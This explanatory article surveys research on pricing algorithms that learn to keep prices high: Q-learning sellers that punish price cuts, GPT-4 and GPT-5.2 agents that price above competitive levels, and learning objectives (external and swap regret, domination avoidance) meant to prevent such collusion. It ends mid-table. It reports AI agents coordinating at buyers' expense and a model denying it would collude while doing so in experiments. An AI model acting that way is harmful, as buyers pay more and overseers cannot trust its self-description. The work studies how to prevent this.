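# Learning objectives that keep AI agents from coordinating on harmful outcomes

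## How learning agents come to coordinate, and how regret is measured

A learning agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action, observes what it earned, and shifts its later choices toward whatever earned more. Firms use such programs to set prices, bid for advertising space and trade securities. Each program works for one owner, but when several operate in the same market, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and the group can settle into a pattern that benefits all the owners at someone else's expense. Pricing is the best-studied case. Two sellers that each pursue their own profit should compete the price down, but if both keep it high, they both earn more and buyers pay more.

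People who agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which competition law forbids. But the law mostly targets the agreement, and programs can arrive at high prices by trial and error without one. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for a learning objective (a standard that an agent's record of play has to meet) under which such prices could not last. Comparing the candidates requires both the market in which the problem first showed up clearly and a way to measure how far an agent's past choices fell short of what it could have earned.

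### The pricing game

Most of the experiments use the same game. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same moment. Buyers then take the first product, the second, or neither. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and they usually give it "logit" demand, in which seller $i$'s share of the buyers is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}.$$

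Here $a$ is the quality of the products, $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ is how different the two products seem to buyers (as $\mu$ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes). Each unit costs the seller $c$, so seller $i$ earns $(p_i-c)\,q_i$ in the round.

A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each buyer it keeps but loses some buyers. If the other seller's price is fixed, these two effects balance at $p = c + \mu/(1-q)$. A single owner of both products keeps the sale when a buyer switches between them, so for that owner the effects balance at a higher price, $p = c + \mu/(1-2q)$. With the usual values ($a=2$, $c=1$, $a_0=0$, $\mu=1/4$), the first equation gives a price of about 1.47 and a profit per seller of about 0.223, and the second gives a price of about 1.92 and a profit per seller of about 0.338. The one-round game is called the stage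 game, 1.47 is its competitive price, and any higher price is supra-competitive. Nisan and Zerah (2026) study the same market in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* but use the reciprocal of $\mu$, so the 1/4 here appears as 4 there.

### How Q-learning sellers punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two copies of a simple program called Q-learning into this market. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a state and an action. In their design the state was the pair of prices from the round before, and the action was one of 15 prices, running from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. That makes 225 states and 3,375 entries. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the whole stream of future profit, discounted, that follows from charging $a$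 in state $s$. After each round the program revises the one entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ the new state, $\alpha$ the weight on new information and $\delta = 0.95$ the discount factor. The term with $\delta$ gives the program its foresight: a price cut that wins buyers today can still end up with a low entry if it leads to a state in which profits are poor. Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest entry. Occasionally it charges a random one, and these experiments become rarer as time passes.

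The programs began with no information about demand and could communicate only through their prices. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They then measured how far average profit had risen from the competitive level toward the monopoly level, as a percentage of the gap between the two. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, this figure was between 70% and 90%, and it was 85% in the setting they examined most closely. (The "roughly 70%" that Nisan and Zerah quote is the bottom of the range.) It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

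Two controls suggest that the high prices were not simply a result of the programs learning badly. When the researchers removed the memory of past prices, so that no program could react to a cut, profits were only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone produces. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the share fell to 16%, and the grid can account for about 12 percentage points of that. So Q-learning does get close to the competitive price when no other price can be sustained.

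After the programs had settled on their prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one to undercut its rival for a single round, then let both carry on as before. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its own price in the next round by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the first cut had been large or small. The program that had undercut its rival also priced low in that round, on average just above the rival. Both prices returned to 1.78 over the next five to seven rounds. The undercutting program gained for one round but lost for several, and its discounted profit fell by 3–4%. Across all sessions, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

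Economists call the rival's reaction a punishment, and it keeps the price up. Nobody wrote it into the code; it consists of table entries. In states where one of the last two prices was low, the highest entry belongs to a low price, and the entries in the states that follow lead the price back up. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes the retaliation as huge and disproportionate, but this is an overstatement, because prices stayed above the competitive level during the price war.

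The result is a weak prediction about shops that run Q-learning, but much stronger evidence that two programs, each rewarded only for its own profit, can learn a working system of punishments that nobody designed. One weakness is that a session in the middle of the grid took about 850,000 rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique since published in *Management Science*, finds that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter for the firm's objective. It also points out that the set-up commits both competitors to the same algorithm. When the researchers in the original study matched settled programs with new partners, the profit share dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. The profit share then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

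### Language models in the same market

The objection about time does not apply to large language models, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the logit market for 300 rounds. In each round, a model received its cost, the last 100 rounds of prices and of its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority, but did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a program.

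The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that profit comes first. The other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level within the 300 rounds. Prices were clearly higher with the version that repeated the profit goal, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for the runs that Fish and colleagues report in figures. The last column shows the profits from these runs on the measure used in the Q-learning study.

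| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller | Share of the profit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| The same, also told to prefer early profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, told again that profit comes first | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

The third row is a surprise. In theory a seller that cares less about the future has less to fear from a price war and should cut more readily. The added instruction made no visible difference to prices, and the models' notes mentioned price wars more often than before. The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026, two years after the first ones, so a much more capable model did not compete the effect away. (Its median profit was 29.19, so a few poor runs pull the average down.)

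The evidence that language models punish price cuts is less direct than it is for the Q-learning programs. Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes and found 239 sentences about price wars among about 88,000, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they rewound the runs to early rounds, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it price again. Over 3,024 such trials the price rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so the notes have a modest influence on the price. In the price data, a seller's price followed its competitor's previous price with a coefficient of 0.10 under the instructions that repeated the profit goal, and 0.02 under the others. This correlation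 is consistent with reward and punishment, but it is small, and nobody forced a price cut on a settled pair of models and measured whether it was profitable.

Whatever the mechanism, a merchant could deploy such a model in good faith, and could even ask it beforehand whether it would collude. When the researchers asked ChatGPT this, it answered no. Airlines such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative-AI pricing tools. Reading a model's instructions or questioning it does not establish how it will behave in a market, which is a reason to look for a standard that applies to the record of play.

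### Regret

Suppose the same stage game repeats for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, one agent plays $a^t$, the others play $b^t$, and the agent earns $u(a^t,b^t)$. Regret compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned under a deviation, a rule that replaces some of the agent's actions while the others' actions stay the same. The kinds of regret differ only in which deviations they allow.

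External regret allows one fixed action for the whole history:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(a',b^t) - u(a^t,b^t)\big].$$

Internal regret allows the agent to pick one action $a$ and replace it by one other action $a'$ wherever it occurred, leaving the remaining rounds alone:

$$R_{\text{int}} = \max_{a,a'} \sum_{t:\,a^t=a} \big[u(a',b^t) - u(a,b^t)\big].$$

Swap regret allows a separate substitute $f(a)$ for every action at once:

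$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(f(a^t),b^t) - u(a^t,b^t)\big].$$

Dividing regret by $T$ gives regret per round. An algorithm is no-regret, in one of these senses, if its regret per round goes to zero against any opponent. The names vary. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, calls external regret "best-in-hindsight regret" and uses "internal regret" as another name for swap regret.

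A small market shows how far apart the three can lie. Let each seller choose a Low, Medium or High price, with these profits for the seller whose price stands on the left:

| | Rival Low | Rival Medium | Rival High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Medium | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A seller earns more by undercutting a rival's High price with Medium, and its best price against Medium or Low is Low. In the competitive outcome, both sellers therefore charge Low and earn a profit of 3 each. Suppose both sellers charge High for two rounds, then Medium for two, then Low for two.

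| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of both sellers | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | |
| Profit earned | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 32 |
| Profit from always Low | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 32 |
| Profit from always Medium | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Profit from always High | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The best fixed price, Low, would have earned 32, the same as the seller earned, so external regret is zero. But charging Medium instead of High would have added 1 in each of the first two rounds, and charging Low instead of Medium would have added 1 in each of the next two. No single replacement gains more than 2, so internal regret is 2. Making both replacements gains 4, and no other price beats Low in the last two rounds, so swap regret is 4, or two thirds per round.

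In every history, neither external regret nor internal regret exceeds swap regret. This holds for external regret because replacing every action with a fixed action $a'$ is one of the swap rules. Swap regret is also at most the number of actions times internal regret. For a fixed set of actions, internal and swap regret therefore go to zero together and can differ only in how fast they do so.

All three measures hold the rivals' actions fixed, so they leave out any punishment a deviation would have provoked. The two Q-learning sellers that settled at 1.78 in the logit market each earn 0.323 a round. Against a rival that stays at 1.78, a price of 1.60 would earn 0.355. Each seller therefore has an external regret of at least 0.032 per round, which does not shrink however long the pair stays at 1.78. Keeping the price high is still sensible for each seller, because a cut would start a price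 war. Regret stays positive because it ignores that price war, which makes it a candidate for detecting collusion that rests on threats.

### Calibration

A different standard applies to agents that forecast what their rivals will do and then act on the forecast. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the agent gives in round $t$ to some event, such as "the rival will price Low", and let $y_t$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The calibration error is

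$$K = \sum_{p} \Big| \sum_{t:\,p_t=p} (p - y_t) \Big|,$$

where the outer sum runs over the forecast values that the agent used. A forecaster is calibrated if $K/T$ goes to zero: among the rounds with a forecast of 30%, the event happens in about 30%, and likewise for every other value.

In the six rounds above, the rival priced Low only in the last two. An agent that forecast 1/3 every time has a calibration error of $|6 \cdot \tfrac13 - 2| = 0$. An agent that forecast 1/4 in the first four rounds and 3/4 in the last two has an error of $|4 \cdot \tfrac14| + |2 \cdot \tfrac34 - 2| = 1.5$, even though its forecasts tracked events far better. Calibration error measures how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies, not how sharp the forecasts are.

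### From regret to equilibrium

Regret measures how well a single agent has done. To determine how a whole market behaves when every agent has low regret, game theorists use equilibrium concepts for the stage game. Let $\sigma$ be a joint distribution over the actions $(a,b)$ of two players. It can be pictured as a mediator drawing a pair from $\sigma$ and privately telling each player its own action.

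The distribution $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if neither player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the mediator. For the first player this means

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[u(a,b)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\sigma[u(a',b)] \quad \text{for every action } a',$$

and the same must hold for the second with the roles exchanged. It is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if neither player gains by replacing any action it hears, so that

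$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[u(a,b)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\sigma[u(f(a),b)] \quad \text{for every rule } f.$$

It is a Nash equilibrium if, in addition, the two players' actions are independent of each other.

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE because "always play $a'$" is one of the rules $f$. Neither converse holds in general. In the small market, the six-round pattern, read as a distribution with weight 1/3 on each of the three matching pairs, is a CCE because no fixed price beats it for either seller. It is not a CE, since a seller told to play High does better with Medium. The market's only CE is Low for both sellers. Medium earns more than High against every rival price, so no seller would follow a recommendation of High. With High ruled out, Low earns more than Medium against both remaining prices.

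The link between regret and these concepts takes only a few lines to prove. After $T$ rounds, let $\sigma_T$ be the empirical distribution of play, which gives each pair of actions a weight equal to the share of rounds in which it occurred. For any rule $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_T}[u(f(a),b)] - \mathbb{E}_{\sigma_T}[u(a,b)] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(f(a^t),b^t) - u(a^t,b^t)\big],$$

because both sides are the same average. If the player's swap regret is zero, the right-hand side is at most zero for every $f$. When this is true of all players, $\sigma_T$ satisfies the definition of a CE. If only external regret is zero, the inequality holds for the constant rules, and $\sigma_T$ is a CCE. As Hartline notes, the argument also runs backwards: if the empirical distribution is a CE or a CCE, the players have no regret of the matching kind.

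Real algorithms reach zero regret per round only in the limit. If every player's regret per round is at most $\varepsilon$, each inequality holds up to an error of $\varepsilon$, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks the empirical distribution approaches the set of equilibria. The lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) state the external-regret version in this form, for any number of players. The theorem does not guarantee that play settles on one equilibrium, or determine which one it ends up near.

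The theorem also implies nothing about play in a particular round. Hartline gives the example of a modified rock-paper-scissors in which ties are bad for both players. The players take turns switching to the best response to the other's last move. Starting from rock against scissors, they cycle forever through the six pairs of moves that are not ties. The average over rounds nevertheless converges to the distribution with equal weight on those six pairs. This distribution is a CE of the game but not a Nash equilibrium, because the players never tie and so their moves cannot be independent. In a market, prices may therefore go up and down forever while the average over rounds satisfies an equilibrium condition.

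### The design question

An objective rules out an outcome if agents that meet the objective cannot produce that outcome in a lasting share of the rounds. Any learner may still charge high prices for a while, because regret per round only has to vanish in the long run.

By this test, vanishing external regret rules out two sellers staying at 1.78 in the logit market, since each forgoes at least 0.032 in every round. It does not rule out the six-round pattern in the small market. Two sellers could repeat that pattern forever with no external regret at the end of each cycle, and each would average 5.33 a round, compared with 3 under competition. Vanishing swap regret does rule out the pattern, but the theorem behind this result assumes that every seller in the market meets the objective, and a seller can ensure that only for its own program.

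## The case for external regret, and the collusion it permits

The six-round pattern in the small market shows that vanishing external regret permits some high prices. It is still the natural condition to try first because it is easy to meet. A program a few lines long can meet it against any opponent, even if the program sees only its own profit. In some classes of games, the condition also gives the guarantees people usually want from an equilibrium.

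### Multiplicative weights

A program must randomize to have low regret against every opponent. Hartline points out that an opponent who has the code of a deterministic algorithm can work out its next action in advance. Suppose there are two actions, and in every round the opponent makes the action the program is about to play pay 0 and the other pay 1. The program earns nothing, but one of the two actions, played in every round, would have earned 1 in at least half of them. An obvious way to learn, playing whichever action has earned the most so far, fails in this way.

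The standard algorithm for this is multiplicative weights, also known as exponential weights or Hedge. Its learning rate $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1, and $h$ is the largest possible payoff in a round.

1. Give each of the $k$ actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out the payoff $u$ that each action would have earned against what the others did.
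4. Multiply each action's weight by $(1+\varepsilon)^{u/h}$, and go back to step 2.

An example from Hartline has two actions, payoffs of 0 or 1, and $\varepsilon = 1$, so an action's weight doubles whenever its payoff would have been 1.

| Round | Weights of A and B | Action that pays 1 | Chance of playing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | A | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | A | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | B | 1/5 |
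| 4 | 4, 2 | B | 1/3 |

The last column adds up to expected earnings of 1.7. Either fixed action would have earned 2, so the expected regret is 0.3. The loss comes mostly from round 3, when the action that the algorithm has become more likely to choose earns less than the other.

The general guarantee follows from tracking the sum of the weights, $W_t$. Let $g_t$ be the program's expected earnings in round $t$, $G$ their total over $T$ rounds, and $\text{OPT}$ the total of the best fixed action. Step 4 multiplies the weight of an action with payoff $u$ by at most $1+\varepsilon u/h$, so

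$$W_{t+1} \le W_t\,(1+\varepsilon g_t/h) \le W_t\, e^{\varepsilon g_t/h}.$$

The sum starts at $k$ and therefore ends no higher than $k\,e^{\varepsilon G/h}$. It also ends no lower than the weight of the best action alone, which is $(1+\varepsilon)^{\text{OPT}/h}$. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

$$G \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{OPT} - \frac{h}{\varepsilon}\ln k.$$

The sum of the weights can grow only as fast as the program's payoffs allow, and a single action that does well is enough to make it grow. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces one part of the regret bound and increases the other. With $\varepsilon = \sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, the regret per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

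The proof holds however the payoffs are generated, whether the rival is another learner, a fixed rule, or an adversary who has read the code but cannot predict the random draws.

A seller in a real market rarely finds out what its other prices would have earned, which step 3 requires, but the algorithm still works if the program uses estimates. The program records the profit from the price it charged, divided by the probability of charging that price, and records zero for every other price. If a price has a 10% chance of being drawn and would earn 3, the program records 30 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which is 3 on average. Very unlikely prices would produce enormous estimates, so the program also occasionally charges a uniformly random price. Hartline shows that regret still vanishes against any opponent, though more slowly. The resulting algorithm is a variant of Exp3.

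### Games in which low external regret is enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The game has a value $v$, which is the average payoff the first player can guarantee and the second player can hold the first to. Whatever mix of actions the second player has used so far, some fixed action would have earned the first player at least $v$ per round against it. A first player without external regret has therefore earned at least $v$ per round. By the same argument, a second player without external regret has lost at most $v$ per round. If neither player has external regret, the average payoff is exactly $v$ and the players' average mixes form a Nash equilibrium, so no stronger condition is needed.

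The second class of games is much larger. Economists and computer scientists measure the harm from selfish behaviour by the price of anarchy, which compares the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost. The usual example is drivers who each pick the fastest route and slow one another down. Let $C_i(s)$ be player $i$'s cost in outcome $s$, $C(s)$ the sum over players, and $s^*$ the outcome with the lowest sum. A game is "smooth" if there are numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu<1$ such that, for every outcome $s$,

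$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s),$$

where $(s_i^*, s_{-i})$ means that player $i$ alone switches to its part of $s^*$. A player without external regret has paid no more on average than if it had always played $s_i^*$. Adding this up over the players shows that the average total cost $\bar C$ satisfies $\bar C \le \lambda C(s^*) + \mu \bar C$, and hence

$$\bar C \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*).$$

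If travel times rise linearly with traffic, the smoothness condition holds with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, so the total travel time of drivers with no external regret is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

The usual proof for Nash equilibria relies on the same step, because a player in equilibrium also gains nothing by switching to $s_i^*$. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows that, for most of the classes of games in which researchers have studied the price of anarchy, an upper bound for pure Nash equilibria carries over unchanged to players who minimize regret. Blum, Hajiaghayi, Ligett and Roth had studied the ratio for such players in 2008 and called it the "price of total anarchy". *The Limits of Smoothness* (Nadav and Roughgarden) proves that bounds of this type hold even for a set of distributions strictly larger than the set of CCEs. So where the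 worst case is already a Nash equilibrium, a stricter learning objective could not improve the bound.

This case is strong for drivers but weak for sellers, because two sellers can both gain by colluding at the buyers' expense, whereas two players in a zero-sum game have nothing to collude about. Another problem is that the welfare bounds usually count only the players. *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* (Ligett and Piliouras, 2011) defines social welfare as the sum of the agents' utilities. In a pricing game the agents are the sellers, so a cartel that raises their total profit counts as an improvement. The paper lists the high profits of regret-minimizing sellers among the cases in which learning does better than the best Nash equilibrium.

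### A price cycle without regret

Nisan and Zerah show how high such prices can go in a simple version of the logit market. Costs are zero, the parameter $\mu$ of the demand formula is 1, and buyers cannot walk away, so every buyer takes one product or the other. A seller that charges $p$ against a rival's price $r$ earns

$$u(p,r) = \frac{p}{1+e^{\,p-r}}.$$

The competitive price is 2, at which each seller earns 1 per round. The sellers could instead both charge 5 with probability 100/105, or 20/21, and both charge 100 otherwise. They can do this by repeating a fixed cycle of 20 rounds at 5 followed by one round at 100. They always charge the same price and split the buyers equally, so each earns 2.5 in a round at 5 and 50 in a round at 100. The table compares these earnings with what one seller would earn from a fixed price while its rival keeps to the cycle.

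| Seller's own price | Profit over the 20 rounds at 5 | Profit in the round at 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rival's | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Always 2 | 38.1 | 2.0 | 40.1 |
| Always 4 | 58.5 | 4.0 | 62.5 |
| Always 5 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 55.0 |
| Always 95.5 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Always 100 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The cycle earns each seller $100/21 \approx 4.76$ per round. The best fixed price, about 95.5, would earn about 4.50, so neither seller has any external regret at the end of a cycle. Buyers pay an average price of 9.52 instead of 2.

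The rare high price deters undercutting because a seller that switches to a fixed price must charge it in every round. Half of each seller's profit comes from the single round at 100. Always charging 4 earns a seller a little more in each ordinary round, but loses it 46 of the 50 it would have earned in the rare one. If it always charges 95.5 instead, it nearly doubles its profit in the rare round but sells almost nothing in the other 20.

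No price in between does better. When the rival charges 5, no price earns more than 2.93 a round, so a fixed price of 20 or less earns at most 58.5 in the ordinary rounds and at most 20 in the rare one. A fixed price above 20 earns less than 0.001 in all the ordinary rounds and at most 94.5 in the rare one. Both totals are below 100.

Unlike the high price of the Q-learning sellers, the cycle does not rest on a threat, because a seller that switched to a fixed lower price would lose even if the rival never reacted. The cycle survives because external regret compares a seller's earnings only with what a single fixed price would have earned. It therefore leaves out a deviation that changes 5 to 3.9 and 100 to 95.5, each only where it occurred, which would add about 53 to the seller's earnings of 100.

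Nisan and Zerah prove that the trick works at any level. For any low price $p_L$ above 2, choose a high price $p_H$ large enough that

$$p_H^2\, e^{-p_H/p_L} \le p_L^2\, e^{-p_L},$$

and let both sellers charge $p_L$ with probability $p_H/(p_L+p_H)$ and $p_H$ otherwise. The result is a CCE. For 5 and 100, the left side is about 0.00002 and the right side about 0.17. Sixty rounds at 50 and one at 3,000 would also do.

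### How much depends on demand

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that buyers must buy from one of the two sellers, so the sellers sell as much when both charge 3,000 as when both charge 2. No real market is like this, and the theorem does not cover the standard market with an outside option, where the monopoly price is 1.92.

The older result concerns the classic Bertrand game, in which the cheaper seller takes the whole market and two sellers with equal prices split it. Competition should push the price down to cost, but Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010 that two sellers without external regret can still earn substantial profits.

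A simple case shows how. Let costs be zero, let prices run from 0 to 1, and let buyers purchase one unit in total at any of these prices, so that a monopolist would earn 1. Both sellers charge the same random price $X$, drawn so that

$$\Pr(X \ge p) = \frac{1}{e\,p} \quad \text{for } p \text{ between } 1/e \text{ and } 1.$$

A seller that always charges just under $p$ wins the market whenever $X$ is at least $p$, so it earns about $p \cdot \frac{1}{ep} = 1/e$ on average for any $p$ in this range. The mean of $X$ is $2/e$, and each seller's half of that is also $1/e$, so a seller gains nothing by undercutting. Each seller earns 37% of the monopoly profit, and the pair earns 74%.

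Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the result to every demand function that does not rise with price in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*. When two sellers have equal costs, there is always a CCE that gives each at least $1/(4e^2)$ of the monopoly profit, or about 3.4%. In the best CCE they computed for each of constant, linear, quadratic and exponential demand, each seller earned roughly $1/e$ of the monopoly profit, or about 37%.

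In the constant-demand case, the same calculation shows that $n$ sellers can together earn at most $n\,e^{1-n}$ of the monopoly profit, which is 41% for three sellers and 9% for five. Maiti and colleagues prove that the cap also falls exponentially for general demand as the number of sellers grows. External regret is thus a fairly good safeguard in a winner-takes-all market with many sellers, but a poor one in a duopoly.

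In one important case it is a perfect safeguard even with two sellers. Suppose seller $i$ sells $a - b\,p_i + d\,p_j$ units at zero cost, with $b > d > 0$, so that its sales depend more on its own price than on its rival's. Let $p^*$ be the competitive price and $x_i = p_i - p^*$. As long as both sellers make sales, switching to $p^*$ would change seller $i$'s profit in a round by exactly

$$b\,x_i^2 - d\,x_i x_j.$$

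In a CCE the average of this expression is at most zero for each seller. But the two expressions sum to at least $(b-d)(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, which is positive unless both prices equal $p^*$, so the only CCE is the competitive outcome. A regulator who relied on external regret would therefore need to know the shape of demand in each market, which is a demanding requirement.

### From an equilibrium to a pair of programs

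Collusive CCEs are a practical concern because learning algorithms can reach them. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) proves by construction that for every CCE, there are algorithms with vanishing external regret that produce it. Applied to the cycle above, the construction stores the 21 prices in both programs. Each program plays through the list repeatedly for as long as its rival does the same. If the rival ever departs from the list, the program switches permanently to a standard algorithm such as multiplicative weights.

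Each program then meets the objective on its own, against any opponent. While the rival follows the list, total regret never exceeds about 8.5, the level it reaches after the first 20 rounds, because the round at 100 more than offsets it. If the rival departs from the list, that round adds at most a fixed amount of regret, and the guarantee of multiplicative weights applies from then on. Regret per round therefore goes to zero in every case, even though two such programs playing each other charge 5 or 100 forever.

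Somebody had to put the same list into both programs, so this pair is a cartel in the ordinary sense, and an investigator who found the list would have a case. But an auditor who checked only for external regret would have to pass both programs. Hartline adds that sellers can reach such outcomes without sharing a list, since a strategic rival can steer some of these learners towards them.

This does not establish how likely an honest learner is to end up there. Maiti and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and that predicting what a particular learner will do requires assumptions about how it explores and updates. When Nisan and Zerah ran multiplicative weights in the standard logit market, it went to the competitive price. Its regret guarantee cannot explain this result, because the two programs with the list also have that guarantee.

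## The case for a weaker condition: avoiding dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah ran multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader in the logit market for a million rounds, on a grid of 15 prices spanning the competitive and monopoly levels. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and plays the action with the highest result. Both algorithms ended at the competitive price, even though low external regret would also have allowed high prices. Some other property must be responsible, and it might make a better objective.

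### Learners that go by the average

Both programs are mean-based, meaning they rarely play an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best one's. Formally, there is a threshold $\gamma(t)$, shrinking to zero, such that if an action's average payoff after $t$ rounds is more than $\gamma(t)$ below another's, the algorithm plays the lower action with probability at most $\gamma(t)$. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate $\varepsilon$ behaves this way because the ratio of two actions' weights depends only on the difference between their total payoffs. After $t$ rounds, an action whose average payoff is $\gamma$ below the best action's has $(1+\varepsilon)^{-\gamma t/h}$ times the best action's weight.

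The average covers every round, including those in which the program played something else. This breaks the collusive cycle of 20 rounds at a price of 5 and one round at 100. Against a rival that keeps to the cycle, always charging 95.5 would earn far more on average than always charging 5 or 100, so a mean-based program would switch from the cycle's two prices to 95.5.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two sellers reach competitive prices in the winner-takes-all market if both use mean-based algorithms with no external regret. The sellers have no costs and choose among the prices $1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. Whatever mix of prices the rival has used, some lower price would have earned at least $1/(24k^2)$ a round more than the top price, so both sellers eventually drop the top price. Once the rounds in which they charged it are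 a negligible part of the history, the same argument applies to the next price down. The result requires both sellers to use such an algorithm, because a rival that anticipates one can steer it towards high prices.

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner prove a more general theorem in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*. In any finite game, mean-based players end up playing only actions that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative earns more whatever the other players do. Removing such actions may make others dominated, so the elimination repeats until no dominated actions remain. The theorem holds even if each player sees only its own noisy payoff and players join at different times. With winner-takes-all demand, the elimination leaves a single price, and with linear demand it leaves at most two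 neighbouring prices. For logit demand, they found the same pattern numerically but did not prove it.

Bichler and colleagues also tested algorithms outside the theorem, over 250,000 rounds with 21 prices and all three kinds of demand. Prices stayed high only when both sellers ran the upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB), which picks the price whose profit could plausibly be highest given how often the program has tried it. UCB does not randomize, so two copies tend to try the same prices in the same rounds and never learn what undercutting would earn. These high prices varied a good deal from run to run, and when UCB was paired with a different algorithm, it priced close to competitively. The theorem is less practical than it looks, because the mean-based version of Exp3 explores too much for too long. Bichler and colleagues therefore ran most of their Exp3 tests with a version that is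 not mean-based.

### Domination-avoiding agents

Nisan and Zerah consider the mean-based property too fragile to serve as the standard, because a program can lose it just by lowering its learning rate over time. They instead require only that an agent stop playing actions that have almost always done worse than some alternative.

Say that action $a'$ $\delta$-dominates action $a$ up to round $t$ if $a$ did at least as well as $a'$ in no more than a fraction $\delta$ of the rounds so far:

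$$\big|\{s \le t : u(a,b^s) \ge u(a',b^s)\}\big| \le \delta t.$$

An agent is domination-avoiding if, for any adversary and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a $\delta>0$ such that for all sufficiently large $T$

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr\big[\text{some action } \delta\text{-dominates } a^t \text{ up to round } t\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose one action always earns 2, and another earns 3 in half of the rounds and nothing in the rest. A mean-based agent has to drop the second action because its average is only 1.5. A domination-avoiding agent may keep it, which is sensible if the agent can tell which kind of round it is in.

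The condition is weaker than being mean-based, but it neither implies nor is implied by having no external regret. An agent that always plays the second action avoids domination, yet its external regret is 0.5 a round. The two programs that follow the price cycle have no external regret, but they violate the condition each time they charge 100, because a price of 95.5 beats 100 whether the rival charges 5 or 100.

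### The cascade

The main theorem is that when all players are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they play any action removed by iterated elimination goes to zero. This holds in every finite game with any number of players. Here, an action is eliminated only if another single action dominates it; domination by a random mix of actions does not count.

A small example in the simple logit market shows how this works. Costs are zero, buyers must buy from one of the two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. The sellers choose from a grid of prices from 1 to 5. The table gives the profit of the seller whose price is on the left.

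| | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Rival 3 | Rival 4 | Rival 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
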